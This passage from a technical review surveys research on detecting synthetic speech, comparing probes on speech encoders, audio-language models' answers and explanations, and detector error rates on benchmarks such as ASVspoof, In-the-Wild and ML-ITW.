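| Attention entropy, trained on the training attacks | 5.95% | 9.69% |
| Attention entropy, trained on seven development attacks and tested on the eighth | 2.98% | 3.49% |

In the first two rows, all eight test attacks were new to the classifier. With WavLM, attention entropy did almost as well as the representation, but the entropy values come from all twelve layers and the representation from only one, so the comparison isn't quite even. With wav2vec 2.0, the gap was wider. The last row is an easier test because the development attacks belong to the same generation of synthesis systems.

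Mallat and colleagues checked whether the heads were just attending to loud moments and found almost no correlation with energy in the most useful heads. They report no similar check for clip length. Shortening a clip by 10% would lower its maximum entropy by about 0.15 bits, the size of the largest gap in WavLM. They cropped long recordings to four seconds, so clip length could matter only if many clips were shorter than that and the fakes tended to be the shortest.

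### Neurons and the silence shortcut

DeepSonar used neuron activations to detect fakes. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used neuron activations to measure which properties of a recording overlap with the difference between real and fake speech. The paper studied HuBERT and a 300-million-parameter XLS-R encoder.

For each 20-millisecond frame of speech, they recorded which neurons were in the most active 1% of their layer. They then calculated how consistently each neuron responded across different speech sounds, separately for real speech, fake speech, silent frames and so on. Subtracting the pattern for real speech from the pattern for fake speech gives a direction $\hat r$ in the space of all neurons. Other contrasts, such as silence against speech, give directions of their own. The overlap is

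$$E = \lVert Q^{\top}\hat r \rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions for the property. For a simple contrast such as silence against speech, $E$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same direction).

To show how much the silence shortcut can matter, Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which trimming the silence raised a detector's EER from 3.6% to 15.5%. In their own analysis, the overlap with silence depended strongly on both the test set and the training:

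| XLS-R version | ASVspoof 2019 LA | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 14.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019 | 30.0% | 12.8% | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5 | 18.6% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The frozen encoder's activations already reflect the shortcut on ASVspoof 2019, so a probe trained on that data could learn to rely on silence. Fine-tuning on the same data doubled the overlap and also produced it on In-the-Wild, where the frozen encoder had almost none. Both effects were much weaker after fine-tuning on the more varied ASVspoof 5 data. These results fit the theoretical concern that fine-tuning on narrow data can distort an encoder's features, and suggest that the variety of the training data matters as much as whether the encoder is fine-tuned.

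The method can also identify fakes whose activations resemble those of real speech. One voice-conversion attack in ASVspoof 2019 reuses part of the original human recording. Its activation pattern had a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the direction for real speech, compared with an average of 0.07 for the vocoders in that set. Speaker gender overlapped with the real–fake direction by at most 1.4% in either frozen encoder.

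The overlap between directions is only a correlation, because Xiao and colleagues compared average patterns for whole groups and did not switch neurons off to test their effect on a detector. They also derived the direction from the difference between those averages, and a trained probe might have a different boundary.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, which makes neuron-level results hard to interpret. Researchers try to separate these properties with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each internal vector from a few entries in a much longer list of learned features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property, such as laughter or background noise.

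No published experiment appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on a speech encoder and used its features to separate real from synthetic speech. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of small versions of Whisper and HuBERT, with 50 active features at a time. The classification tasks were gender, background noise, accent and emotion. More than half of the features reappeared when training was repeated with a different random seed, so the method is fairly stable on speech.

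*Sparse deepfake detection promotes better disentanglement* (Teissier, Tahon and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work on fake speech. It applies one component of sparse autoencoders to the last layer of AASIST. This step keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. With 95% of the values at zero, the detector had an EER of 23.36% on ASVspoof 5. AASIST was trained on real and fake speech, so the result does not show what sparse features from an independent encoder would reveal. For images, *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a deepfake detector's layers and found that a small subset of features tracked visible faults such as blurred boundaries.

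Sparse features might not improve accuracy. Aparin and colleagues note that one study of text models found no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks, while another reported strong results in detecting AI-generated text. Sparse features could be more useful for explaining a detector. *Watching the Wrong Thing*, an audit of two speech detectors, points out that asking which frequencies revealed a fake no longer makes sense once an encoder supplies AASIST's input. Features that correspond to silence, jitter or compression noise would let researchers remove one cue at a time and measure how much the detector relies on it.

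## What audio-language models encode and what they answer

Probing experiments can find evidence inside an encoder that speech is synthetic, but most users of an audio-language model read only its text answer. The evidence may not affect that answer, because the language model either discards it or retains it without using it.

### From recording to answer

Voxtral, the open model that Weizman and colleagues studied, has a typical design. A Whisper encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. An adapter, made of a few small layers, shortens the sequence and converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for text. The language model processes these vectors together with a written question, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) examines an exception,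 Gemma 4 12B, which has no dedicated speech encoder.

Besides reading the generated text or training a probe on the vectors, a researcher can compare the probabilities of two fixed answers. Weizman and colleagues use "spoof" and "bonafide", which Voxtral splits into three tokens each, and compute

$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}\log P(\text{spoof}) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log P(\text{bonafide}),$$

where $P$ is the probability of generating that word, given the recording and the question. Unlike a one-word answer, $S$ is a graded score, so it has an EER.

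A probe is always trained on labelled real and fake speech, but a model can answer in text without that training. If a probe outperforms such a model's answers, some of its advantage may come from the labels.

### Voxtral before and after its language model

Weizman and colleagues froze Voxtral and trained linear probes on averaged vectors from the adapter's output and from the language model's last layer. They then retrained two versions, updating the whole adapter and small matrices added to the attention layers. One version kept only the encoder and adapter, with a small classifier on top, and the other was the full model, which they scored with $S$. The table gives EERs on the evaluation recordings.

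| Test set | Frozen, probe before the language model | Frozen, probe after the language model | Retrained encoder part | Retrained full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 5.48% | 7.17% | 0.40% | 0.41% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 13.57% | 17.34% | 6.70% | 6.46% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 9.64% | 19.20% | 4.76% | 3.88% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 9.75% | 19.09% | 5.08% | 4.25% |

In the frozen model, the probe did worse on all four test sets when placed after the language model, and its error rate about doubled on two of them. Weizman and colleagues suggest this is because Voxtral learned mainly from tasks such as transcription and translation, which depend more on what someone said than on fine acoustic detail.

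The paper does not score the untrained model's text answers, because their wording may vary. The experiment therefore compares two stages of the model, not its internals with its answers. Computing $S$ for the untrained model would have avoided the wording problem, but the paper reports $S$ only after retraining. The experiment also probed only the language model's last layer. An encoder's last layer is usually a poor choice for detection. If the same is true of the language model, its earlier layers might still hold the evidence in an accessible form.

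After retraining, the language model outperformed the small classifier on three of the four test sets, reversing the earlier result. The language model's only information about the recording is the adapter's output, so it must have either used that information better than the small classifier did or helped to train a better encoder.

Its contribution was modest, though. The full model's 4.25% EER on ASVspoof 5 partly reflects an extra training objective that the encoder part did not have. Without that objective, the full model's EER was 4.46%, and it also had more trained parameters than the encoder part (55.1 million against 37.4 million). Retraining the encoder mattered more, since the EER was 7.01% when Weizman and colleagues froze it and retrained only the adapter and language model. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test recordings, so they do not cover differences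 between training runs.

### Answers from untrained models

In *ALLM4ADD*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2025) directly asked four versions of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, two generations of an open audio-language model from China, whether the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation recordings were fake. They tried five phrasings, such as "Is this audio fake or real?" Average accuracy was between 10% and 14%.

These figures look far worse than guessing mostly because of a bias toward the answer "real". One version labeled every recording real under all five prompts. Its accuracy of 10.32% is the share of real recordings in the test, and a model that labeled everything fake would have scored 89.68%. Gu and colleagues also counted undecided answers as wrong.

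In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) avoided this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, on which a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. They tested six newer models on up to 1,000 recordings from each of 16 test sets. The models' averages ranged from 52.1% to 64.7%. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 90.2% on ASVspoof 2021 DF but only 51.2% on SpoofCeleb, which contains fakes of celebrities' voices, and 52.4% on LibriSeVoc, a set of vocoded speech.

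Xiao and Dang also trained linear classifiers on a frozen speech-recognition encoder, Qwen3-ASR, and tested them on the recordings from which they had drawn the language models' samples. The EER was 0.3% on SpoofCeleb and 0.0% on LibriSeVoc. A linear classifier on a speech-recognition encoder can therefore separate real from fake speech almost perfectly on recordings where general audio-language models answer at chance. However, the classifiers learned from the training parts of both collections, so they may have relied partly on cues specific to them. The encoder was also separate from Qwen3-Omni, so the result does not show what Qwen3-Omni's own representations contained. No study yet appears to have compared an untrained model's answers with a probe on its own internals, using the same real and fake recordings.

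The closest parallel is a study of speaking style by Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Heard but Not Heeded*. They used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. They trained linear probes on every layer of three audio-language models, always testing the probes on a speaker absent from the training data, and separately asked each model to describe the tone. The probes reached 82% to 85% accuracy in the late encoder layers, while the models' descriptions were right for only 20% to 54% of the recordings (chance was 14%).

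A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably predict what a model will answer. In Qwen2-Audio, probe accuracy stayed at 78% to 80% through all the language model's layers, yet only 19.7% of the model's descriptions were correct. Its answers depended mostly on the words. For "Go to hell!", it answered "angry" or "disgusted" for six of the seven styles. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which also learned to generate speech, probe accuracy fell to about 74% by the last layer, but 53.7% of the descriptions were correct.

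Some of the gap comes from scoring, because the probes had learned the seven labels, while the models gave free descriptions that Koduru and colleagues had to sort into categories. Synthesis artefacts are also subtler than whispering or laughter, so a language model might lose them more easily.

### Answers after training

Audio-language models make far fewer errors on familiar data after training on labelled speech. Gu and colleagues retrained Qwen-Audio to answer "Fake" or "Real" and compared the probabilities of the two words. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, the equal error rate was 1.30% with a frozen encoder and 0.41% with a trainable one, against 0.83% for AASIST. With a sixteenth of the training data, about 1,600 recordings, the rates were 3.13% with the frozen encoder, 2.45% with the trainable one and 5.54% for AASIST.

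The advantage shrank on unfamiliar recordings. On In-the-Wild, the models trained on the full data had EERs of 32.04% with the frozen encoder and 26.99% with the trainable one. Both beat AASIST's 43.02%, but a fine-tuned HuBERT encoder with a very simple classifier fell between them at 30.54%. Adding a language model with billions of parameters therefore helped little or not at all compared with fine-tuning a good encoder.

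El Kheir, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Acoustic Grounding for Generalizable LLM-Based Deepfake Voice Detection*, found that retraining the language model could lower accuracy. They trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA and averaged accuracy over ASVspoof 2021 LA, In-the-Wild, MLAAD and the 2019 test set. A fine-tuned Whisper encoder reached 91.8% with a frozen language model but 87.8% when they retrained the language model too. Increasing the frozen language model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters made almost no difference.

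This seems to conflict with the Voxtral results, where retraining the language model helped. One likely reason is that Weizman and colleagues tested only on ASVspoof collections. Another is the training data. Voxtral's language model helped most on ASVspoof 2021 DF and ASVspoof 5, and the training set for ASVspoof 5 was about seven times larger.

El Kheir and colleagues also gave the language model 88 acoustic measurements of each recording as text, including average pitch and loudness. With these in the prompt, retraining the language model raised average accuracy to 94.5%, slightly above the frozen model's 94.2%. The measurements came from the same recording, so they added no new information, but they put some of the recording's information in a form that the language model could use.

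Xiao and Dang provide the most direct comparison between a trained answer and a frozen probe. Their model, VeriSpoof, combines the Qwen3-ASR encoder with a small language model and scores the likelihood of full-sentence answers. A version of the same size, trained on more data, has a pooled EER of 2.14% on the Speech DF Arena test sets, the lowest of any system with public weights. For the basic version, they report results on the same recordings as the probe:

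| Recordings | Linear classifier on the frozen encoder | VeriSpoof's trained answer |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| CodecFake+ (speech rebuilt by neural codecs) | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Mean of ten sets without added degradation | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Mean of six sets with noise, echo or compression | 31.3% | 5.2% |

The trained answer did better on average, but the systems compared differed in several ways. Xiao and Dang had adapted VeriSpoof's encoder to the task and trained the model on noisy, reverberant and compressed speech, which probably accounts for much of the gap on degraded recordings. Their other experiments suggest that the language model contributed little to detection. With the same frozen language model, changing the training data and how the encoder was used lowered the EER on ASVspoof 5 from 9.56% to 4.27%. Across four different language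 models, the average detection EER ranged only from 1.85% to 2.31%.

The language model mattered much more for questions about how a fake was made. In one test, VeriSpoof had to identify which of two acoustic models had produced a recording, so chance accuracy was 50%. Its training data included both acoustic models, but never with the vocoders used in the test.

| Language model | Probe on the encoder | Probe on the adapter's output | Model's answer |
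|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 66% | 52% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 84% | 64% | 86% |

A probe could find the evidence in Qwen2.5, but the model's answers were no better than guessing. MiniCPM5's answers were far more accurate than the probe on its adapter's output, so poor accuracy from a linear probe does not prove that the evidence has been lost. A language model can combine the adapter's output vectors in more complicated ways than a linear probe can.

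### Two ways to read Qwen2-Audio

Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, compared an audio-language model's generated answers with a classifier on the hidden states of the same kind of model. They trained four detectors on about 127,000 mixtures of speech and background sound, in which either part could be real or fake. Two were the encoders XLS-R and Whisper, each fully fine-tuned with a linear classifier. The other two were versions of Qwen2-Audio with small trained add-on matrices, one of which generated the word "real" or "fake" while the other had a classification head in place of its text output.

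The detectors had to flag a mixture if any part was fake. Ge and colleagues then measured how well each detector separated fully real mixtures from those in which only the speech or only the background was fake. The figures are mean EERs over three training runs. The middle columns split the fake speech by source.

| Detector | All fake speech | SoulX-Podcast | MLAAD | ASVspoof 5 | Fake background |
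|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 21.21% | 36.70% | 4.61% | 4.08% | 9.50% |
| Whisper | 23.15% | 41.43% | 4.21% | 2.86% | 8.29% |
| Qwen2-Audio, classification head | 23.74% | 49.52% | 9.03% | 6.81% | 13.38% |
| Qwen2-Audio, generated answer | 23.25% | 41.52% | 9.56% | 6.65% | 12.91% |

On fake speech overall, the generated answer and the classification head differed by half a point, less than the variation between training runs. Reading the adapted model's internals directly therefore gave no clear advantage. Neither version probed a frozen model, so the result does not show whether the hidden states of a model without this added training contain evidence missing from its answers.

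The overall figures also don't show how badly the detectors did on SoulX-Podcast, a podcast-style speech generator that was absent from the training data. All four had EERs between 37% and 50% on its speech, compared with less than 10% on the two sources in the training data. The generated answer had an EER eight points lower than the classification head, and the fine-tuned XLS-R encoder did best. The experiment cannot show how much of the failure was due to the new generator and how much to the conversational speaking style. When the background was also fake, the EER on SoulX-Podcast mixtures fell to between 16% and 20%, probably because the detectors detected the fake background rather than the fake speech.

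Ge and colleagues removed one frequency band at a time from the test recordings to find out which frequencies the detectors relied on. Removing the lowest band, below 0.8 kHz, raised XLS-R's EER on fake speech from 21.21% to 32.53%, but raised the EERs of the two Qwen2-Audio versions by only about two points. Whisper was most sensitive to the highest band, from 7.2 to 8 kHz, whose removal raised its EER from 23.15% to 28.43%.

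Removing that band lowered both Qwen2-Audio versions' error on fake speech to about 21.3%, but raised their error on fake backgrounds from about 13% to 20%. The band therefore seems to carry cues about the background, which mislead a detector only when the background is real and the speech is fake.

Ge and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the encoder determines which frequencies a detector uses. Removing the band from 0.8 to 2.4 kHz tripled the Whisper detector's error on fake backgrounds, but slightly lowered that of Qwen2-Audio, which also has a Whisper encoder. The detectors had also never trained on filtered sound, so unfamiliar audio, rather than missing evidence, may have caused some of the increases in error.

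They also examined which words the adapted hidden states were most strongly associated with. The top words fitted the task in the version that generated answers, such as "natural" and "phony", but included unrelated words such as "Sleep" in the version with a classification head. Similar error rates can thus come from quite different internal representations.

### Whether the stated reasons support the verdict

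Unlike a bare score, an audio-language model's output can also include an explanation of the verdict. In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) tested whether such explanations are reliable. They trained five open models, including Qwen2-Audio, on ASVspoof 2019 to comment on six aspects of a recording, such as prosody, breathing sounds and recording quality, before giving a verdict.

Explanations did not generally make the verdicts more accurate. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 95.6% for Gemma 3n and rose from 92.1% to 97.0% for Audio Flamingo 3. The models also often misjudged the six aspects of the sound that their explanations depend on. On separate recordings with expert labels, the best of the five models answered only 49.4% of questions about these aspects correctly, so a model can reach the right verdict while describing the sound wrongly.

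Nguyen and colleagues then altered the recordings and measured coherence, the share of stated observations that support the model's own verdict. Acoustic attacks such as noise and pitch changes lowered coherence by 14 percentage points on average. These attacks also succeeded more often against models that explained themselves (47%) than against those that did not (34%). Changes to the wording of the speech succeeded 62% of the time but lowered coherence by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. When these changes succeeded, the models usually gave a consistent explanation for the wrong answer.

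A classifier trained on these patterns recognised altered recordings with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 77.6%. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a way explanations can be useful even when the verdict is wrong. But the classifier also received the model's confidence in its verdict, which had the largest effect in their regression analysis. Its F1 score dropped to 53.7% on explanations from models trained on another source of synthetic reasoning. AI models wrote all the training explanations, so training on human-written ones might produce different behaviour.

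Xiao and Dang trained VeriSpoof to write explanations that software can check, including the times at which synthetic speech begins and ends. This helped with recordings in which only a word or two was fake. On one such collection, PartialEdit, VeriSpoof caught 78.4% of fakes when it answered immediately and 99.6% when it first wrote down where the synthetic speech was. On ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild, writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

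They also tested whether the verdict depended on the explanation by replacing the stated location with a claim that no part was synthetic. Before training on such reversals, the model still answered "spoof" for 42% of the fakes from unfamiliar MLAAD generators, so its verdict did not depend on the written explanation alone. After the training, it followed a reworded version of the claim in 99.5% of cases. The verdict then matched the explanation, but the explanation could still be wrong. On PartialSpoof, where recordings contain many short fake segments, the overlap between the stated and true locations was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

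## Tests on unseen generators and real-world recordings

In 2022, Müller and colleagues published In-the-Wild, a dataset of recordings made outside the laboratory, with early evidence that detectors do much worse on such recordings. They rebuilt twelve detectors, none with a pretrained encoder, and trained them on ASVspoof 2019 LA. RawGAT-ST, AASIST's predecessor, had an EER of 1.2% on the ASVspoof evaluation recordings and 37.2% on In-the-Wild. RawNet2's EER rose from 4.4% to 33.9%, which was the lowest of the twelve on In-the-Wild. AASIST was not among the twelve, but Dowerah and colleagues later measured its EER on In-the-Wild at 43.0%.

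Many detectors that used spectrograms did worse than chance on the new recordings. One detector's error rate rose from 22% to 91%, which suggests that it had learned a cue that had the opposite meaning in those recordings.

Müller and colleagues then retrained RawNet2 on all of ASVspoof 2019, which raised the number of generation systems in its training data from 6 to 19. The EER on In-the-Wild barely changed, at 33.1%. They suggest that the extra recordings helped little because they all derive from the same studio corpus.

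In-the-Wild is no longer a hard test. Detectors that use XLS-R have reached error rates of about 5% when trained only on ASVspoof 2019, and AASIST reached 2.2% with Lin and colleagues' much broader training recipe. Newer collections of found recordings are much harder.

### Recordings from social media

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from media that people suspected of being fake in 2024. They collected it from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mostly by journalists. The dataset includes 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. Because users often submitted clips that they could not judge themselves, both the real and the fake recordings are probably harder than average to classify.

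Chandra and colleagues tested three public detectors as released, then fine-tuned each on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest. Only P3 uses a pretrained encoder.

| Detector | Type | AUROC, ASVspoof 2019 LA | AUROC, new recordings | AUROC after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Waveform classifier | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 84% |
| RawNet2 | Waveform classifier | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 82% |
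| P3 | Encoder-based | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 86% |

The encoder-based detector did best before fine-tuning, but its AUROC of 0.58 is too low to be of much practical use, and it labelled every clip fake. After fine-tuning, it was only 0.01 ahead of AASIST. Training on relevant recordings mattered far more than the type of detector. The last two columns no longer test unseen conditions, since the training clips came from the same year and sources. The best commercial detector had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 89%.

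The labels favour detectors that agree with commercial ones. When the labelling team could not trace a clip to its source, they marked it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think it helps explain why commercial detectors did so well.

The fine-tuned detectors were still about 7 points less accurate on languages other than English and 18 points less accurate on clips with background music. Music also raised the share of missed fakes by 26 points, which matters because people who make deepfakes often add it.

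For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a more recent collection from seven platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. It has 28.4 hours of speech from 180 public figures in 14 languages. They used released versions of existing detectors where they could and trained the others on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The table gives EERs.

| Detector | Type | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild | ML-ITW |
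|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | Waveform classifier | 6.0% | 44.9% | 47.6% |
| RawGAT-ST | Waveform classifier | 1.9% | 33.2% | 42.1% |
| AASIST | Waveform classifier | 1.9% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | Encoder-based | 0.2% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ML_SSLFG | Encoder-based | 0.5% | 5.1% | 40.5% |
| ALLM4ADD | Audio-language model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 43.7% |
| HoliAntiSpoof | Audio-language model | 1.1% | 18.5% | 42.5% |
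| FT-GRPO | Audio-language model | 0.5% | 27.0% | 50.0% |

(The table leaves out a third encoder-based detector, XLSR+SLS. Its EER was 40.5% even on ASVspoof 2019 LA, which suggests a fault in the released model or the way it was run.)

The two encoder-based detectors were far more accurate than any waveform classifier on In-the-Wild, but this advantage disappeared on ML-ITW, another collection of internet recordings. Adding XLS-R to AASIST raised the EER on ML-ITW from 41.9% to 49.4%.

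The makeup of the collection may explain part of the difficulty. Fakes make up 86% of the clips from Douyin but only 8% of those from YouTube. If one platform's compression shifts a detector's scores, the shift will affect real and fake speech unequally and change the pooled EER. Li and colleagues also labelled some clips as fake because the words were clearly out of character for the speaker, so a few labels may be wrong. But wrong labels alone can't explain the poor results, because the same XLS-R detector reached 27.7% with different training data.

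These results also show that a threshold can work poorly on new data. On In-the-Wild, the XLS-R detector had an EER of 7.3%, so some threshold would have classified about 93% of the clips correctly, but its actual accuracy was 56%. *Reality Check* tested five detectors with thresholds chosen in advance. On In-the-Wild, the F1 score fell from 91.4% with a threshold chosen in hindsight to 64.7% with thresholds chosen in advance.

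### A linear probe on 84 newer generators

A fine-tuned detector's performance reflects the combined effects of its encoder, classifier and retraining. To audit benchmarks, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this mixing in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* by using only linear probes on frozen models. They argue that if a linear probe on a general-purpose encoder does almost as well as a specialised detector, the benchmark mostly measures how well a model represents speech in general, and a high score is weak evidence of forensic ability.

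For audio, they probed the averaged vectors from each layer of a frozen XLS-R. They rescaled every value using the mean and standard deviation of the training recordings. For each layer, they trained two linear classifiers on ASVspoof 2019 LA: logistic regression and a ridge classifier, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights.

On the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation recordings, the best probe, a logistic regression on layer 6, had an EER of 4.78%. Pagon and colleagues compare this with the five best single systems in the 2019 contest, whose EERs ranged from 4.04% to 7.01%. Only one of them beat the probe, but these systems are weak by current standards. AASIST averaged 1.13% on the same recordings. A linear probe on XLS-R is clearly worse than a good waveform classifier on data from the same studio corpus.

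Another test used the English part of MLAAD version 9, with fakes from 84 text-to-speech systems. The best probe here, the ridge classifier on layer 18, caught a mean of 88.84% of the fakes per generator, with a median of 93.1%. It caught every clip from several systems, including WhisperSpeech and E2-TTS, but only 52.0% of those from Microsoft's VibeVoice, 48.2% from Kyutai-TTS and 39.2% from DeepGram.

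MLAAD contains only fakes, so these figures do not show how often the probe would mislabel real speech as fake. A detector that called every recording fake would score 100%, and one that answered "fake" at random 90% of the time, the share of fakes in the ASVspoof training set, would score about 90%. The probe does respond to something in the recordings, because random answers would not produce scores that range from 39% to 100% across generators. But without a false alarm rate, the average score is not evidence of accurate detection.

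Pagon and colleagues then looked for a reason why some generators are harder. They treated each generator's clips as a cloud of points in XLS-R's representation space and summarised the cloud by its centre $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes its spread in every direction. The Fréchet distance between two clouds is

$$d_F = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\,(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

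where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one dimension, it reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, the squared difference between the centres plus the squared difference between the spreads. For each new generator $g$, they computed

$$\Delta(g) = d_{\text{real}}(g) - d_{\text{spoof}}(g),$$

where $d_{\text{real}}$ is its distance from the real training speech and $d_{\text{spoof}}$ is its distance from the nearest generator in the training set. A generator at a distance of 10 from real speech and 4 from a known generator has $\Delta = 6$. A negative $\Delta$ means that the new fakes lie closer to real speech than to any known fakes.

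Generators with a larger $\Delta$ were easier to detect. For the ridge classifier, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the share of fakes caught was 0.70, which would account for about half of the variation between generators. The correlation for distance from real speech alone was only 0.36. A new generator can therefore be easy to detect because it resembles an old one, even if its output is close to real speech. Pagon and colleagues conclude that such generators make a test set look more varied than it is.

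Some of this correlation follows from the method. The probe divides the same space into a real side and a fake side, so clips near the known fakes will usually fall on the fake side. The 0.70 is also the highest value from any XLS-R layer. Pagon and colleagues describe $\Delta$ as a diagnostic that does not establish the cause of a detector's errors. A developer could still use it to identify new generators that the training data does not yet cover.

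### Two linear probes with opposite results

Beheshti and colleagues also trained logistic regression on XLS-R representations of ASVspoof 2019 LA, but its accuracy on unfamiliar data was near chance. Pagon and colleagues' logistic regression on layer 9 detected 86.83% of unfamiliar fakes.

The two results may not conflict, because they use different measures. Beheshti and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which counts false alarms. If a new collection's recording conditions pushed every score towards "fake", and a probe flagged 87% of both the fake and the real recordings, it would score 87% on Pagon and colleagues' measure but 50% on balanced accuracy. Training on nine fakes for every real recording makes a shift towards "fake" more likely, unless the classifier corrects for the imbalance.

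Beheshti and colleagues also used four statistics for each value instead of only the mean, so their classifier had four times as many inputs in which to find chance patterns. A single click or burst of noise can strongly affect two of those statistics, the maximum and minimum. Their test recordings also differed, and some were compressed or sent through phone codecs.

The difference in measures seems the most likely explanation. This would be easy to test by running Pagon and colleagues' probe on real English speech from M-AILABS, the corpus that supplied the texts for MLAAD, and reporting the false alarms and the EER. A low EER with a balanced accuracy near 50% would mean that only the threshold had failed to transfer.

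### Detectors tested on one generator at a time

Pooled scores can hide large differences between generators. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four waveform classifiers and four detectors built on XLS-R separately on each of six text-to-speech systems and nine vocoders. All eight detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The real speech came from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings. The table shows EERs for five of the text-to-speech systems, and its last two columns are averages over the four detectors of each type.

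| Generator | AASIST | XLS-R with AASIST | Mean, waveform classifiers | Mean, XLS-R detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 14.2% | 41.2% | 29.9% | 25.2% |
| Grad-TTS | 37.7% | 3.4% | 37.4% | 13.4% |
| YourTTS | 42.7% | 28.6% | 39.2% | 14.8% |
| Matcha-TTS | 41.7% | 35.9% | 40.6% | 44.5% |
| MaskGCT | 56.9% | 45.2% | 59.8% | 34.7% |

XLS-R detectors had the lower average error on four of the five. Every detector had the same labelled training data, so this is good evidence for encoders. The advantage varied widely, though. On Matcha-TTS, all the XLS-R detectors did badly, and a waveform classifier had the best result (24.3%). On MaskGCT, which uses a neural codec, all four waveform classifiers did worse than chance, and the best XLS-R detector still had an EER of 24.9%.

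Detectors with the same encoder and training data also differed in which generators they failed on. One had an EER of 2.6% on FastSpeech2 and 44.3% on Grad-TTS. The other three did well on Grad-TTS (2.3% to 3.5%) and much worse on FastSpeech2 (26.7% to 41.2%). The encoder, XLS-R, must have represented usable evidence about both generators, but each classifier had learned to use only some of it. The voices may also explain part of the difference, because systems that cannot clone a speaker, such as FastSpeech2, produced all their clips in a default voice. One unusual voice could therefore shift a detector's scores for that generator.

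Newer vocoders were generally harder to detect, judging by the best detector on each. The lowest EER was 0.57% on an early group that includes MelGAN and 25.9% on BigVGAN. RawNet2, however, had a lower EER on the newer SiFi-GAN (25.2%) than on HiFi-GAN (46.1%). The vocoders in these tests rebuilt natural recordings, so the wording, timing and intonation were human, and detectors could identify the fakes only from traces the vocoder left.

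### Qwen3-TTS and other recent generators

In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight released detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Seven are text-to-speech systems from 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. They also made ten altered copies of each fake, with changes such as compression or added noise.

| Detector | Type | Training data | EER, unaltered fakes | EER, fakes with white noise |
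|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST2 | Graph network | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 54.4% | 67.5% |
| RawNet2 | Waveform classifier | ASVspoof 2021 DF | 51.3% | 27.9% |
| AST | Spectrogram transformer | ASVspoof 5 | 26.7% | 17.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | Encoder-based | ASVspoof 2019 | 41.0% | 32.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, "Large" | Encoder-based | Mixed | 39.9% | 61.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0, "DF" | Encoder-based | Mixed | 53.9% | 69.5% |
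| wav2vec 2.0, "ASVspoof5" | Encoder-based | ASVspoof 5 | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Speaker-recognition model | No fake speech | 46.5% | 33.3% |

Using an encoder did not reliably help. Of the two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, the one with wav2vec 2.0 did better (41.0% against 54.4%), but of the two trained on ASVspoof 5, the one with wav2vec 2.0 did much worse than the spectrogram transformer (52.6% against 26.7%). These are single released models with different designs, so neither pair isolates the effect of an encoder. But the results show that having an encoder doesn't guarantee that a downloaded detector will work on recent fakes.

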